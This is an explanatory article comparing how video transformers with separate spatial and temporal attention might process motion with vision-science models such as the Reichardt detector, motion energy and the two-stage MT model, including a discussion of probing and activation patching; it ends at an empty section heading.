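# Motion and object tracking in factorized space-time video transformers, compared with vision science

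## Video transformers with separate spatial and temporal attention, and how they are studied

A video transformer is a neural network that turns a video clip into a set of vectors, one for each small piece of the picture, and repeatedly updates every vector with information from the others. Engineers use them to recognise actions, follow points through a video, answer questions about footage and steer robots. An operation called attention moves information between the vectors, and the computation it requires rises steeply with the length of the clip. Many video transformers therefore mix information across space and across time in separate steps. A spatial step relates the parts of one frame to each other, and a temporal step relates what appears at one location in successive frames.

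Motion is a change of position over time, so it involves both space and time. Research on human and animal vision offers precise accounts of how a visual system can compute it. Some use motion energy, the output of filters that respond to movement in one direction. Others use optical flow, a field that gives each point in a frame its displacement to the next frame. Researchers separately study how observers keep track of which object is which while several move. Designers of general-purpose video transformers do not build in any of these computations, so a trained network that performs one must have learned it. Whether networks with separate spatial and temporal attention learn such computations depends on what their architecture allows, and the evidence that they do depends on what experiments on their internal activity can establish.

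### From a clip to tokens

The transformer began in machine translation, where it processed a set of vectors, or tokens, that represented words. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (Karim and Wildes, 2023) describes how the Vision Transformer (ViT) applied the design to still images by cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch as one token. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which does the same to every frame of a clip.

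TimeSformer's standard clip has 8 frames of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches per frame and 8 × 196 = 1,568 per clip. Each patch holds 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. The network multiplies these values by a learned matrix to get the patch token, then adds a learned vector that encodes the patch's place in the frame and the frame's place in the clip. Attention treats its input as an unordered set, so without this vector the network would have no information about where or when a patch occurred. The network also uses a classification token, which belongs to no patch. This token gathers information from the others, and the network computes its final answer from it.

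A token can also cover more than one frame. *ViViT* (Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues, 2021) compared single-frame patches with tubelets, which are blocks that span several consecutive frames and become one token each. A tubelet of two frames and 16 by 16 pixels holds 1,536 colour values, which a learned matrix combines into a token. This mixes some spatial and temporal information before any attention takes place, which matters for any claim about what a model with separate spatial and temporal attention can detect. TimeSformer's patches come from single frames, so it can combine information across frames only through temporal attention.

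How well tubelets work depends on the starting values of the tubelet matrix. When Arnab and colleagues used random values, accuracy on Kinetics-400, a collection of YouTube clips with 400 action labels, was 73.2%. It reached 79.2% when the matrix started with nonzero weights only for the tubelet's central frame, so that the model had to learn to use the other frames. Single-frame patches gave 78.5% with the same number of tokens.

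In the formulas below, N is the number of patches in a frame and T is the number of time steps. With tubelets, T can differ from the number of frames, as *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) points out. For example, 32 frames grouped into two-frame tubelets give T = 16.

### What happens inside a layer

A transformer passes its tokens through a stack of layers, 12 in the "Base" size that both TimeSformer and ViViT use. Attention works as follows. From each token the layer computes three shorter vectors by multiplying the token with three learned matrices: a query q, a key k and a value v. To update one token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of every token it may read from. It divides each product by √d, where d is the length of the query, and converts the results into positive weights that sum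 to 1 with the softmax function:

α = softmax(q·k / √d)

The output is the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight α. Tokens whose keys closely match the query contribute much more than the others. Because the weights depend on the content of the clip, the same layer can route information differently for different videos, which a fixed filter cannot do.

Each layer runs this procedure several times in parallel with different matrices, and each copy is called a head. The Base size has 12 heads, each working with vectors of length 64 out of the token's full length of 768. One head might match patches of similar colour while another gathers information from neighbouring positions. The layer joins the heads' outputs and maps them back to the full length.

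An MLP (multilayer perceptron) follows attention. It is a small network of two linear maps with a nonlinear function between them. It processes each token separately, so it moves no information between places or times. But it can combine the information that attention has gathered into a token, for example by responding only when two features are both present.

Attention and the MLP both add their output to the token instead of replacing it. Each token's running sum across layers is called the residual stream. A feature that an early layer adds to the stream stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. Most experiments on a transformer's internals read from this stream or alter it.

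### Four ways to mix space and time

*Joint attention* lets every token attend to every token in every frame. With NT tokens, a layer makes (NT)² comparisons between queries and keys. It can directly compare a patch at the left edge of one frame with a patch at the right edge of another.

TimeSformer's *divided attention* puts two attention steps in each layer. In the temporal step, a token attends only to tokens at the same location in other frames. In the spatial step that follows, it attends only to tokens in its own frame. The layer makes NT² comparisons across time and TN² across space. For one patch of the standard clip, Bertasius and colleagues count N + T + 2 = 206 comparisons with divided attention and NT + 1 = 1,569 with joint attention, including the classification token. ViViT's "factorised self-attention" uses the same two steps in the opposite order. Another ViViT variant uses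 a single attention step, with half the heads assigned to space and half to time.

The order of spatial and temporal attention seems to matter little. Bertasius and colleagues found that accuracy was 0.5% lower with spatial attention first, and Arnab and colleagues found no difference as long as the temporal attention weights started at zero.

Another ViViT design, the *factorized encoder*, separates space and time more coarsely. A spatial transformer first processes each frame completely and condenses it into one vector. A second transformer then relates the T frame vectors to each other, making T² comparisons per layer. This second transformer receives no separate patch tokens, so it can use information about where something was in a frame only if that frame's vector encodes it.

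The temporal step can also be *recurrent*. Pătrăucean, He and colleagues (2024), in *TRecViT*, kept spatial attention and replaced temporal attention with a running memory at each location. The memory h at time t follows the rule

h(t) = λ(t) · h(t−1) + √(1 − λ(t)²) · i(t) · x(t)

where x(t) is the incoming token, i(t) controls how much of it enters, and λ(t), between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old memory remains. All products run element by element. With λ at 0.9, a trace fades to about 35% of its strength in ten steps. Pătrăucean and colleagues got better results on video when they let the starting values of λ go down to 0.6, which gives part of the memory a very short span. Every location applies the same learned rule but has its own memory, and nothing passes between locations during this step. The work grows in proportion to the number of frames during training. At inference each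 new frame costs the same however long the video has run.

The table shows how much computation one layer uses to mix tokens for TimeSformer's 8-frame clip and for its 96-frame version, both with N = 196. The counts leave out the classification token.

| Pattern | Cost per layer | 8 frames | 96 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | (NT)² comparisons | 2,458,624 | 354,041,856 |
| Divided | TN² + NT² comparisons | 319,872 | 5,494,272 |
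| Factorized encoder, spatial layer | TN² comparisons | 307,328 | 3,687,936 |
| Factorized encoder, temporal layer | T² comparisons | 64 | 9,216 |
| Spatial attention with recurrence | TN² comparisons and NT memory updates | 307,328 and 1,568 | 3,687,936 and 18,816 |

Joint attention makes about 8 times as many comparisons as divided attention at 8 frames, and about 64 times as many at 96 frames. In the TimeSformer experiments, joint attention ran out of graphics memory when clips had 32 frames or when frames were 448 by 448 pixels.

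For ViViT's 32-frame clip, splitting attention cuts the number of comparisons between tokens by a factor of almost 15, but total arithmetic fell only from 455 to 372 billion operations. This is partly because the MLPs and the query, key and value maps still run on every token, and the second attention step needs its own maps. The factorized encoder needed 284 billion operations and ran more than three times as fast as the joint version.

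No attention pattern is the most accurate in every comparison. Bertasius and colleagues found divided attention slightly more accurate than joint attention on Kinetics-400 (78.0% against 77.4%), though their divided model had 121 million parameters and their joint model had 86 million. Arnab and colleagues found joint attention more accurate on the same dataset (80.0% against 77.4%), but their factorized encoder did best on a smaller dataset of kitchen videos. For predicting the next frames of simulated physical systems, *Video Prediction of Dynamic Physical Simulations With Pixel-Space Spatiotemporal Transformers* (2025) reports that joint attention did considerably worse in preliminary tests. Kinetics is also a poor test of motion processing, since a TimeSformer with no temporal attention does nearly as well on it.

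### Which models belong to which class

Separate spatial and temporal attention remains common where a model has to run fast or handle long input. *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026) gives a robot controller a visual memory by adding temporal attention to every fourth layer of an ordinary image transformer. In the temporal attention, each patch attends only to the patch at the same position in the present and past frames. The change adds no learned parameters. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) uses the same scheme in another robot model. *ChronoDreamer* (2025), a network that predicts what a robot's camera will show after a given action, alternates spatial and temporal attention through 24 blocks.

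*VideoPrism* (2024), a large general-purpose video encoder, uses the factorized-encoder design, with a spatial transformer followed by four temporal layers. Adding more temporal layers did not improve the largest model.

The recurrent class includes *TAPNext* (Zholus, Doersch and colleagues, 2025), which tracks chosen points through a video. It adds one token per tracked point to the TRecViT architecture, beside the image patches of each frame. Every layer first runs the recurrence along time and then runs attention within each frame, which lets point and image tokens exchange information. The recurrence keeps a memory for each image patch's fixed location and for each tracked point, wherever it moves. *TAPNext++* (2026) uses the same architecture and trains it on sequences of 1,024 frames.

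The encoders that researchers have examined most closely for motion use joint attention. *VideoMAE* (2022) describes an ordinary ViT with joint attention over 2 × 16 × 16 tubelets, trained to fill in hidden parts of a video. Training hides about 90% of the tokens, which keeps the computation for joint attention manageable. *VideoMAE V2* (2023) also uses joint attention.

V-JEPA 2 is also a ViT on 2 × 16 × 16 tubelets, but Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) trained it to predict the network's own internal representation of hidden regions instead of their pixels. One released version takes 64 frames of 256 by 256 pixels, which become 32 time steps of 256 tokens each, or 8,192 tokens in total (*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Egocentric State-Change Features in Frozen V-JEPA Representations*, 2026). Joint attention over these tokens takes about 67 million comparisons per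 head in every layer, while divided attention would take 2.4 million.

Findings about V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE, which use joint attention, may not apply to models with separate spatial and temporal attention. In a joint model, one head can compare a patch in one frame with a patch at a different position in the next frame. No single head in a divided model can do this, because the information has to arrive in two steps, one spatial and one temporal. A mechanism that depends on the direct comparison would have to take another form or be absent.

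Training matters as well as architecture. In *V-JEPA-LM*, Kim, Kim and Choi (2026) played clips backwards and measured how consistent the direction of the resulting change in an encoder's tokens was across clips. On their scale, 1 means an identical change in every clip, and random directions give about 0.001. They tested three encoders that all use joint attention. V-JEPA 2.1, the successor of V-JEPA 2, scored 0.037 to 0.039, VideoMAE scored 0.003, and ViCLIP, which was trained on captions, scored 0.001.

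### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a chosen quantity, such as the direction of motion, from a network's internal activity. They record the activity for many clips and train the probe on part of the recordings, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe then predicts the quantity on clips it was not trained on, the activity contains information about that quantity. A linear probe computes only a weighted sum of the activity, but probes can be much larger. Assran and colleagues evaluate V-JEPA 2 with probes that contain four layers of attention, and a probe of that size can do a good deal of computation itself.

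Ablation removes or blocks part of a network to see what stops working. A researcher may silence a head, delete one direction from the residual stream or block attention between frames. The result depends on what replaces the removed activity. Setting the activity to zero can put the network into a state that no real video would produce. *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for analysing the models that score language-model answers, lists this weakness. Performance may collapse in such a state because later layers receive abnormal input, whether or not the missing part carried the quantity of interest. Substituting activity from another real input reduces this problem.

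Activation patching copies internal activity from one run of a network into another. For example, a network might correctly label the direction of motion in a clip of a ball rolling right and in the same clip reversed. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two ways to patch. Denoising copies activity from the clean run (the rightward clip) into the corrupted run (the reversed clip). If copying a single attention head's output changes the network's answer to "right", that output was sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies activity from the corrupted run into the clean one. If the network then no longer answers "right", the activity that was replaced was necessary for the correct answer.

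These tests can give different results. When two heads carry the same information, noising can miss both, because corrupting either one alone may change nothing. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the choice of metric and corruption method can also change which parts appear important. Those experiments used language models of up to 6 billion parameters, so the best settings for video remain uncertain.

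### Decodable, used, and computed by a named algorithm

Researchers make claims of three strengths about how a network handles a quantity such as speed. The weakest is that a probe can decode the quantity from the network's activity. A stronger claim is that the network uses the quantity, so that changing its internal representation changes the output in the expected way. The strongest is that the network computes the quantity with a specific algorithm, such as motion energy.

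High probe accuracy can mislead even about what information a model's activity contains. SigLIP is an image encoder that processes each frame separately, so none of its tokens can encode movement. Yet Kim and colleagues trained a linear probe on SigLIP's tokens that identified the direction of motion with 97.4% accuracy, close to the 98.8% they obtained from V-JEPA 2.1. Position in the first time step was enough to solve the task, perhaps because objects that move right tend to start on the left. A second probe distinguished forward from reversed clips 65.3% of the time, although reversal only changes the order of SigLIP's tokens. That probe received tokens from all the frames, so it could compare them across time itself.

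*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe for a concept can perform better than chance even when the concept is entirely absent from a model's activations, as long as a correlated feature is present.

A model can also encode a quantity without using it to produce its output. Kim and colleagues attached V-JEPA 2.1 to a language model, trained the combination on ordinary captions and questions, and tested it on 540 questions about the relative speed of two playbacks of a clip. With three possible answers, chance was 33.3%. A linear probe on the encoder's activity got 86.7% right, and a probe on the connection between the encoder and the language model got 83.5%. The combined system got only 33.7% right, and gave the same answer to a clip and its re-timed copy 89% of the time. The language model received the speed information but did not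 use it, so the result leaves open what V-JEPA 2.1 does with speed internally. It does show that a successful probe is not enough to conclude that the whole system uses the information.

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews mixed results on whether probes identify features that language models use. In one experiment, researchers altered a model's activity along directions that a probe had found and concluded that probes can identify such features. In another, researchers removed properties that probes could read and concluded that the model does not always use what a probe finds. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends treating a probe's success as a hypothesis to test with interventions.

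Kim and colleagues trained a version of their system with re-timed, reversed and mirrored clips, and it answered speed questions well. They then deleted eight directions associated with speed from every visual token. Accuracy on speed questions about clips that accelerate or slow down in combinations absent from training fell from 98.9% to 65.7%. Deleting random directions that accounted for the same share of the activity left it at 97.2%. Scores on a general video benchmark fell by 0.8 points after either deletion, so the damage was fairly specific to speed. On the relative-speed questions, however, deleting the speed directions lowered accuracy only from 98.7% to 91.5%. The system therefore uses those eight directions but must also have other ways to determine speed.

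Even when evidence shows that a network uses speed information, the network could be computing speed in several ways. It could match points between frames and measure how far they moved, apply filters tuned to particular speeds, or add up how much the pixels change from one frame to the next. All three methods could produce a decodable speed signal that the network needs for its answers. To show that a network computes motion energy, researchers would have to find pairs of direction-tuned space-time filters a quarter cycle apart in phase, show that later stages square and add their outputs, and show that disturbing those stages changes the direction the network reports as the motion-energy model predicts. Behaviour can help distinguish the algorithms when they give different answers to the same stimulus, but they seldom do so on ordinary video.

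## How vision science explains the detection of motion

### The Reichardt detector

A single point on the retina can register a change in light but not the direction of motion, because a dark spot darkens the point in the same way whether it arrives from the left or the right. To detect direction, a visual system has to compare at least two points at different times. Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt proposed a simple circuit for this, which became the classic model of motion detection in insects. *Can Transfer Entropy Infer Information Flow in Neuronal Circuits for Cognitive Processing?* (Tehrani-Saleh and Adami, 2019) describes how the circuit works by delaying, multiplying and subtracting signals.

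Let A and B be the signals from a left and a right receptor, and let A′ and B′ be copies of those signals delayed by a time τ. The circuit computes

output = A′B − AB′

Suppose a spot of light crosses the left receptor at step 1 and the right receptor at step 2, and the delay τ is one step. At step 2 the delayed left signal and the current right signal are both 1, the other two signals are 0, and the output is +1. If the spot moves the other way, the output is −1. Steady light on both receptors makes all four signals 1, and the products cancel. The response is strongest when the spot takes time τ to travel between the receptors.

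A single detector does not measure speed, however. Researchers often test motion detectors with a grating, a pattern of stripes whose brightness follows a sine wave. If the brightness is c·cos(kx − ωt), where c is the contrast, k the spatial frequency and ω the temporal frequency, two receptors a distance Δx apart give

output = c² · sin(kΔx) · sin(ωτ)

The speed of the grating is ω/k, but the output depends on k and ω separately, and on contrast. The output also has the wrong sign when the stripes are so fine that the receptors are between half a cycle and a full cycle apart.

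Van Santen and Sperling (1984), in *Temporal covariance model of human motion perception*, adapted the circuit to human vision by replacing the point receptors with filters tuned to a band of spatial frequencies. Their experiments supported the multiplication step because, under special conditions, people's performance depended on the product of the contrasts of neighbouring bars. Adding a stationary pattern had no effect. The results also ruled out Reichardt's original version as a model of human vision.

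Many different circuits can perform the same motion-detection task. Tehrani-Saleh and Adami used simulated evolution to produce small logic circuits that had to classify a stimulus's direction of motion using input from two receptors at two time steps. Of 100 runs, 98 ended with a perfect circuit. These circuits had between 4 and 17 logic gates, and on average about five were essential.

### Motion as orientation in space and time

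The review *Motion psychophysics* (Burr and Thompson, 2011) begins in 1985, when several influential models of motion perception appeared in a single volume of one journal. One was the motion energy model, which Adelson and Bergen (1985) developed in *Spatiotemporal energy models for the perception of motion* as an alternative to matching models. A matching model finds the same feature in two successive frames and calculates its speed by dividing the distance it moved by the time between the frames. Adelson and Bergen pointed out that people also see motion in a rapid sequence of random noise patterns, where it is unclear what the features are or which ones should be matched.

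Their alternative treats a video as a block with two dimensions of space and one of time. For a vertical bar that moves sideways, a slice through the block with position across the page and time down the page contains all the relevant information. The bar leaves a vertical stripe if it is stationary and a slanted one if it moves, with more slant at higher speeds. Detecting motion is then the same problem as detecting the orientation of a line in a picture, which neurons in the visual cortex solve with filters that have elongated positive and negative regions.

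A filter that detects motion in this way must be slanted in space-time, and a space-time separable filter is not. A separable filter has the form f(x)·g(t), so it applies the same time course at every position. Its response to a drifting grating with spatial frequency k and temporal frequency ω oscillates with amplitude |F(k)|·|G(ω)|, where F and G are the Fourier transforms of f and g. Reversing the grating's direction changes ω to −ω. Because g is real-valued, |G(−ω)| equals |G(ω)|, so the filter responds equally strongly to both directions and can detect motion but not its direction.

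A slanted filter is hard to build directly because each position needs its own delay, but the sum of two suitable separable filters can be slanted. Adelson and Bergen took this construction from earlier work by Andrew Watson and Albert Ahumada, and showed that it needs at least two separable filters.

The same energy model explains why people see motion in films, which consist of still frames. In the space-time slice, a film of a moving bar looks like a staircase instead of a smooth slanted stripe. The staircase and the stripe share most of their coarse structure, so a slanted filter tuned to coarse structure responds to both. The handbook chapter *Motion Perception* (2013) notes that researchers had previously attributed motion in films to a separate process.

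### From slanted filters to motion energy

The response of one slanted filter still rises and falls as a grating drifts past, and is sometimes zero. It also changes sign when a black bar replaces a white one. Adelson and Bergen removed both problems by squaring and adding the responses of a quadrature pair, which is two filters with the same slant whose patterns are a quarter cycle apart. When one filter responds as the sine of the grating's position, the other responds as the cosine. Because sin² + cos² = 1, the sum of their squares stays constant while the grating moves.

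The full model has four steps:

1. Apply two spatial filters to the image. Adelson and Bergen used the second derivative of a Gaussian (bell) curve, which is symmetric or "even", and the third derivative, which is antisymmetric or "odd".
2. Pass each result through two temporal filters, one slower than the other. These have the form (κt)ⁿ e^(−κt) [1/n! − (κt)²/(n+2)!], where κ sets the time scale, with n = 3 for the faster filter and n = 5 for the slower one. This gives four separable responses: A and B from the faster filter, A′ and B′ from the slower one.
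3. Add and subtract these responses in pairs to get four slanted filters, two for each direction. Square the outputs and add them within each pair:

   rightward energy = (A′ + B)² + (A − B′)²

   leftward energy = (A′ − B)² + (A + B′)²

4. Subtract leftward from rightward energy. The result, called opponent energy, is positive for rightward motion and negative for leftward motion.

Adelson and Bergen included the last step because human vision behaves as though opposite directions compete. Two gratings that drift in opposite directions over the same place look like one flickering grating. After a person watches motion in one direction for a long time, stationary things appear to drift the other way.

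### A grating that moves a quarter cycle per frame

Two frames are enough to show how the calculation works. Suppose a grating of contrast 1 has phase φ on the first frame, relative to an even and an odd spatial filter. The filters then give e1 = cos φ and o1 = sin φ. If the grating moves right by a quarter cycle, its phase rises by 90 degrees, and the filters give e2 = −sin φ and o2 = cos φ on the second frame. If it moves left by a quarter cycle, they give e2 = sin φ and o2 = −cos φ.

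The first frame supplies the delayed responses (A′ = e1, B′ = o1) and the second frame the current ones (A = e2, B = o2). The leftward energy is therefore

(o1 + e2)² + (e1 − o2)²

For the leftward shift this is (2 sin φ)² + (2 cos φ)² = 4. For the rightward shift both brackets are zero. Neither result depends on φ, so the starting position of the stripes doesn't matter.

A calculation that uses only separable filters can subtract each filter's two responses before squaring:

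(e1 − e2)² + (o1 − o2)²

This gives 2 for both directions, so it measures how much the image changed but not the direction of motion. Squaring and adding can recover direction only if the network has first combined the even response from one frame with the odd response from the other.

For a rightward shift of δ, the leftward energy is 2 − 2 sin δ, the rightward energy is 2 + 2 sin δ, and the separable version is 2 − 2 cos δ. The separable version has the same value for δ and −δ, so it cannot distinguish left from right at any speed.

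| Rightward shift per frame | Rightward energy | Leftward energy | Opponent energy | Separable version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Quarter cycle | 4 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Half cycle | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Three quarters of a cycle | 0 | 4 | −4 | 2 |

When the grating jumps right by three quarters of a cycle, the model gives the wrong direction, because the grating looks as if it had moved a quarter cycle left. People make the same mistake in the "fluted square wave" illusion. A square wave is a sum of sine waves. The two strongest are the fundamental and the third harmonic, whose stripes are one third as wide. When the pattern jumps right by a quarter of its cycle, the third harmonic jumps by three quarters of its own. If an experimenter removes the fundamental, the third harmonic becomes the strongest component and people see the pattern jump left.

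Another illusion, reverse phi, follows from the same table. If black and white swap places between frames, e2 and o2 change sign, which is the same as adding half a cycle to the shift. A quarter-cycle step to the right then gives the energies of a three-quarter-cycle step, and the model signals leftward motion. When a pattern of random bars steps right and reverses contrast on every step, people often see it move left.

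The energies also depend on contrast. Halving the grating's contrast divides each energy by four, so one detector cannot distinguish a faint pattern moving at its preferred speed from a strong pattern moving at another speed. Adelson and Bergen suggested that the visual system compares several detectors. In the two-frame example, opponent energy divided by the sum of the two energies is sin δ at any contrast.

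### How far the two models are equivalent

Multiplying out the squares in the energy model gives

rightward energy − leftward energy = 4(A′B − AB′)

The final output of the motion energy model is four times the output of a Reichardt detector that uses the same spatial and temporal filters. Adelson and Bergen showed that this holds for almost any choice of filters, including the simple blurred receptors of the insect models. For most clearly visible stimuli, an experimenter who sees only the final output cannot tell the two models apart.

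The energy model and the Reichardt detector are no longer exactly equivalent when the slanted filters are sums of three or more separable ones, and the equivalence can also fail when a threshold acts on intermediate stages. People can detect very faint leftward and rightward motion independently. This fits the energy model, which computes the energy in each direction separately before subtracting. A Reichardt detector never computes these energies separately, because its products A′B and AB′ are not rightward and leftward energy. Emerson, Bergen and Adelson (1992) showed in *Directionally selective complex cells and the computation of motion energy in cat visual cortex* that the stage holding the energy of a single direction matches no stage of the Reichardt model, so recordings from inside the circuit can distinguish the two models. Recordings could in principle do the same in a video transformer,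 where researchers can record every intermediate value.

### The aperture problem

A local motion detector responds to only a small part of the image, where the motion of an edge is ambiguous. This ambiguity is called the aperture problem. If a long slanted line moves horizontally behind a small round window, only its movement at right angles to itself is visible, because movement along the line changes nothing in the window. Perrinet and Masson (2012), in *Motion-based prediction is sufficient to solve the aperture problem*, note that people at first tend to see a slanted line move at right angles to itself, and that the perceived direction then shifts towards the true one.

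Each edge still limits what the true velocity v can be. If n is a vector of length 1 at right angles to the edge, and s is the speed measured in that direction, then

v · n = s

On a plot of all possible velocities, this equation is a straight line. A second edge with a different orientation gives another line, and if both edges belong to one rigid object, its velocity is the point where the lines cross. Researchers call this the intersection of constraints.

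A plaid, made by laying one grating over another, can test this. Suppose a plaid moves right at 10 degrees of visual angle per second, and its gratings, seen alone, appear to move in directions 60 degrees above and 60 degrees below rightward. Each grating then appears to move at 10 × cos 60° = 5 degrees per second. The two constraint lines cross at the plaid's true velocity, 10 degrees per second to the right, while the average of the two grating velocities is only 2.5 degrees per second to the right.

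### A two-stage model of area MT

In primates, the analysis of motion begins in the primary visual cortex (V1) and continues in the middle temporal area (MT). Neurons in V1 respond to the separate gratings in a plaid. If a V1 neuron prefers rightward gratings, its response to plaids has two peaks, one for each plaid direction that makes one of the gratings move right. Anthony Movshon and colleagues found in the 1980s that about a third of MT neurons, called component cells, behave the same way. Another third, called pattern cells, respond to the direction of the whole plaid, with a single peak.

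Simoncelli and Heeger (1998), in *A Model of Neuronal Responses in Visual Area MT*, explained pattern cells with two stages that perform the same kind of computation. In the V1 stage, each model neuron applies a slanted space-time filter to the image. There are 28 filters, with different space-time orientations, at every location. If the output of filter n is Lₙ, the response is

Sₙ = K · max(0, Lₙ)² / (Σₘ max(0, Lₘ)² + σ²)

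where K sets the maximum response and σ determines how quickly it levels off as contrast rises. Dividing by the summed activity of many neurons makes the response depend less on contrast. The model then averages these responses over nearby positions to obtain a form of motion energy.

Each neuron in the MT stage adds up motion energy from V1 neurons with different preferred orientations and spatial frequencies. Its choice of inputs follows from a property of rigid motion. When a pattern moves with velocity (vx, vy), every sine-wave component of it satisfies

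ft + vx·fx + vy·fy = 0

where fx and fy are its spatial frequencies and ft is its temporal frequency. This equation describes a tilted plane, and each velocity has its own. A model MT neuron gives positive weight to V1 neurons whose preferred frequencies lie on the plane for its velocity and negative weight to those far from it. It then squares the result and divides by the activity of the MT population, as in V1.

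In the model, a single grating excites the MT neurons whose preferred velocities lie along its constraint line. A plaid excites neurons along two such lines, and activity is highest where they cross, so the model finds the intersection of constraints without explicitly solving for it. Two transparent textures that slide over each other produce two peaks in the population's activity, one for each velocity.

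### What recordings from MT show

In *Compound Stimuli Reveal the Structure of Visual Motion Selectivity in Macaque MT*, Zaharia, Goris and colleagues (2019) tested whether MT neurons pool their inputs along a plane. They analysed 21 V1 and 112 MT neurons, comparing the plane model with one in which neurons have separate preferences for direction, spatial frequency and temporal frequency. The separate-preference model better described nearly all V1 neurons. For most MT neurons, the two models fitted responses to single gratings equally well, but the plane model fitted responses to plaids better, especially for pattern cells.

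Unlike the separable filters described earlier, a neuron in the alternative model can be direction-selective, because it has a preferred direction as well as separate preferences for spatial and temporal frequency. But its preferred speed changes with the pattern. If the neuron always prefers 4 cycles per second, its preferred speed is 4 degrees per second when the stripes repeat once per degree and 2 degrees per second when they repeat twice per degree.

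Rust, Mante and colleagues (2006), in *How MT cells analyze the motion of visual patterns*, fitted a single two-stage model to individual MT neurons and reproduced the full range from component to pattern selectivity. A continuous range can still include more than one kind of cell. Trepka, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *A modular neural circuit for computing the motion of objects*, used high-density recordings in macaques and found that component and pattern neurons are distinct cell types in separate modules, and that pattern neurons combine inputs from a range of component neurons. This supports a hierarchy from local to pattern motion but places an important step of it inside MT, whereas pattern cells in Simoncelli and Heeger's model take their inputs directly from V1.

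The order of responses also fits a hierarchy. Smith, Majaj and Movshon (2005), in *Dynamics of motion signaling by neurons in macaque area MT*, found that component cells begin to respond 6 milliseconds before pattern cells on average. In people, *Shared Mechanisms Drive Ocular Following and Motion Perception* (2024) reports that eye movements in response to a plaid first favour the higher-contrast grating, then shift towards the direction of the whole pattern.

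Perrinet and Masson consider this gradual shift a problem for models in which signals only flow forward. Simoncelli and Heeger's model describes steady responses but not their timing. Perrinet and Masson add that averaging more independent measurements of a slanted line makes the estimate more precise but leaves it just as biased. In their simulation, each estimate of position and velocity is used to predict where the motion should appear next. The simulation gives more weight to measurements that fit the prediction, and the estimate gradually converges on the true direction without special detectors for corners or line endings. Zaharia and colleagues likewise suggest that recurrent connections within MT may help produce pattern-invariant tuning.

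The Institute of Neuroscience's *Beyond Inheritance* (2026) summarises a decade of research indicating that V1, MT and a later area, MST, each compute velocity anew, so MT would not simply inherit its direction signals from V1. Small receptive fields early in the hierarchy would handle slow motion, and larger ones later would handle fast motion.

When researchers showed monkeys two overlapping patterns moving at different speeds, many MT neurons responded at low speeds as if the slower pattern were absent, and at high speeds they averaged the two, according to the reviewers of *Neural coding of multiple motion speeds in visual cortical area MT* (2026).

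Vision scientists are also uncertain how the brain turns the activity of many MT neurons into one perceived direction. In *Expanding the V1-MT model to the estimation of perceived fluid direction*, Kawabe (2025) asked people to judge the direction of flowing liquid in 15 clips and compared two ways of getting a single direction from a V1-MT model. The most active direction differed from people's judgements by 48 degrees on average, while a weighted average of all directions differed by 11 degrees. For rigidly moving noise, both methods were within about 2 degrees of the true direction. Even the weighted average explained judgements well for only about half of the liquid clips.

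### Motion energy and optical flow

Optical flow is the displacement of each point in the video, and a system could compute it from motion energy, by matching points, or in some other way. Motion energy is one way of processing the video, and it produces a set of filter responses, each of which also depends on contrast and pattern. Where two transparent textures overlap, these responses can show two directions at the same point, but an ordinary flow field can represent only one displacement there.

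One classic method of computing optical flow turns out to be closely related to motion energy. It assumes that a moving point keeps its brightness. In one dimension this gives Ix·v + It = 0, where Ix is the rate at which brightness changes across space, It is the rate at which it changes over time, and v is the velocity. The best single estimate of v over a small region is −Σ(Ix·It) / Σ(Ix²). Since 4·Ix·It = (Ix + It)² − (Ix − It)², the estimate can also take the form

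v = [Σ(Ix − It)² − Σ(Ix + It)²] / (4·Σ(Ix²))

The ratio is opponent energy, computed from two sums of separable filters, divided by the energy of the static pattern. Heeger and Simoncelli (1993) build their model of velocity on this common framework.

Tangemann, Kümmerer and Bethge (2024), in *Object segmentation from common fate*, explain that the modern optical flow networks they tested compute features for each of two frames separately and then match them, while the motion energy model filters the pixels of several frames directly. The energy model's local measurements are more ambiguous, so it needs a second stage. But it does not depend on matching features across frames, which is an advantage when the stimulus consists of random dots.

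### Motion that energy models miss

People can also see motion that produces no net motion energy. Take a stationary pattern of random black and white dots and let its contrast vary in a wave that travels right. The brightness relative to the average is

n(x) · [1 + m·cos(kx − ωt)]

where n(x) is randomly +1 or −1 and m is the depth of the variation. No dot moves, and on average the leftward and rightward energies are equal, yet people see the wave move. Researchers call this second-order motion, as opposed to the first-order motion of brightness patterns. Squaring the brightness solves the problem. Because n(x)² is always 1, only the travelling wave remains, and an ordinary energy detector can find its direction. Most models of second-order motion therefore add a nonlinear step before the motion filters.

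Physiologists have disagreed about whether MT neurons detect second-order motion. Simoncelli and Heeger describe one study that found many neurons with similar direction preferences for first-order and second-order motion, and another that used different stimuli and found very few.

A third kind of motion depends on what the observer attends to. In 1992 Patrick Cavanagh superimposed a colour grating on a brightness grating moving in the opposite direction. People who watched passively saw motion in the direction of the brightness grating, but they could also follow the coloured bars with their attention, and then they saw those move. Zhong-Lin Lu and George Sperling later proposed that human vision has three motion systems: one for brightness, one for second-order features such as contrast, and a slower one that tracks whichever parts of the scene are most salient. Attending to a feature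 makes it more salient, so attention can determine which way an ambiguous display appears to move. Attention here means an observer's selection of part of a scene, not the weighted sum that a transformer computes.

Whether perceived motion follows an object's identity also depends on timing. Adelson and Bergen cite an experiment by Julian Hochberg and Virginia Brooks in which a shape, such as a triangle, could be seen as taking a short path and turning into a square or taking a longer path and remaining a triangle. People saw the short path when the images followed each other rapidly, but tended to see the longer one at slower rates. Adelson and Bergen accept that such slow, long-range motion may require matching. Tracking several objects at once is a separate ability, with its own experiments and theories.

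### Signatures to look for in a network

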